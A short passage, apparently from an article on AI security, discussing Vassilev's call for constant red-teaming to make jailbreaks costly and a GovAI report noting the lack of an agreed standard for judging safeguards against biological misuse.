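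Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, continual updates and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. His goal is to make finding a new jailbreak cost more than attackers can afford. That is sensible, but it requires a target cost, and attackers' budgets vary enormously. A cost of $14,000 would discourage most casual attackers but do little to deter a ransomware gang or a government. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether a safeguard is effective, or how much stronger it should become as models grow more capable.
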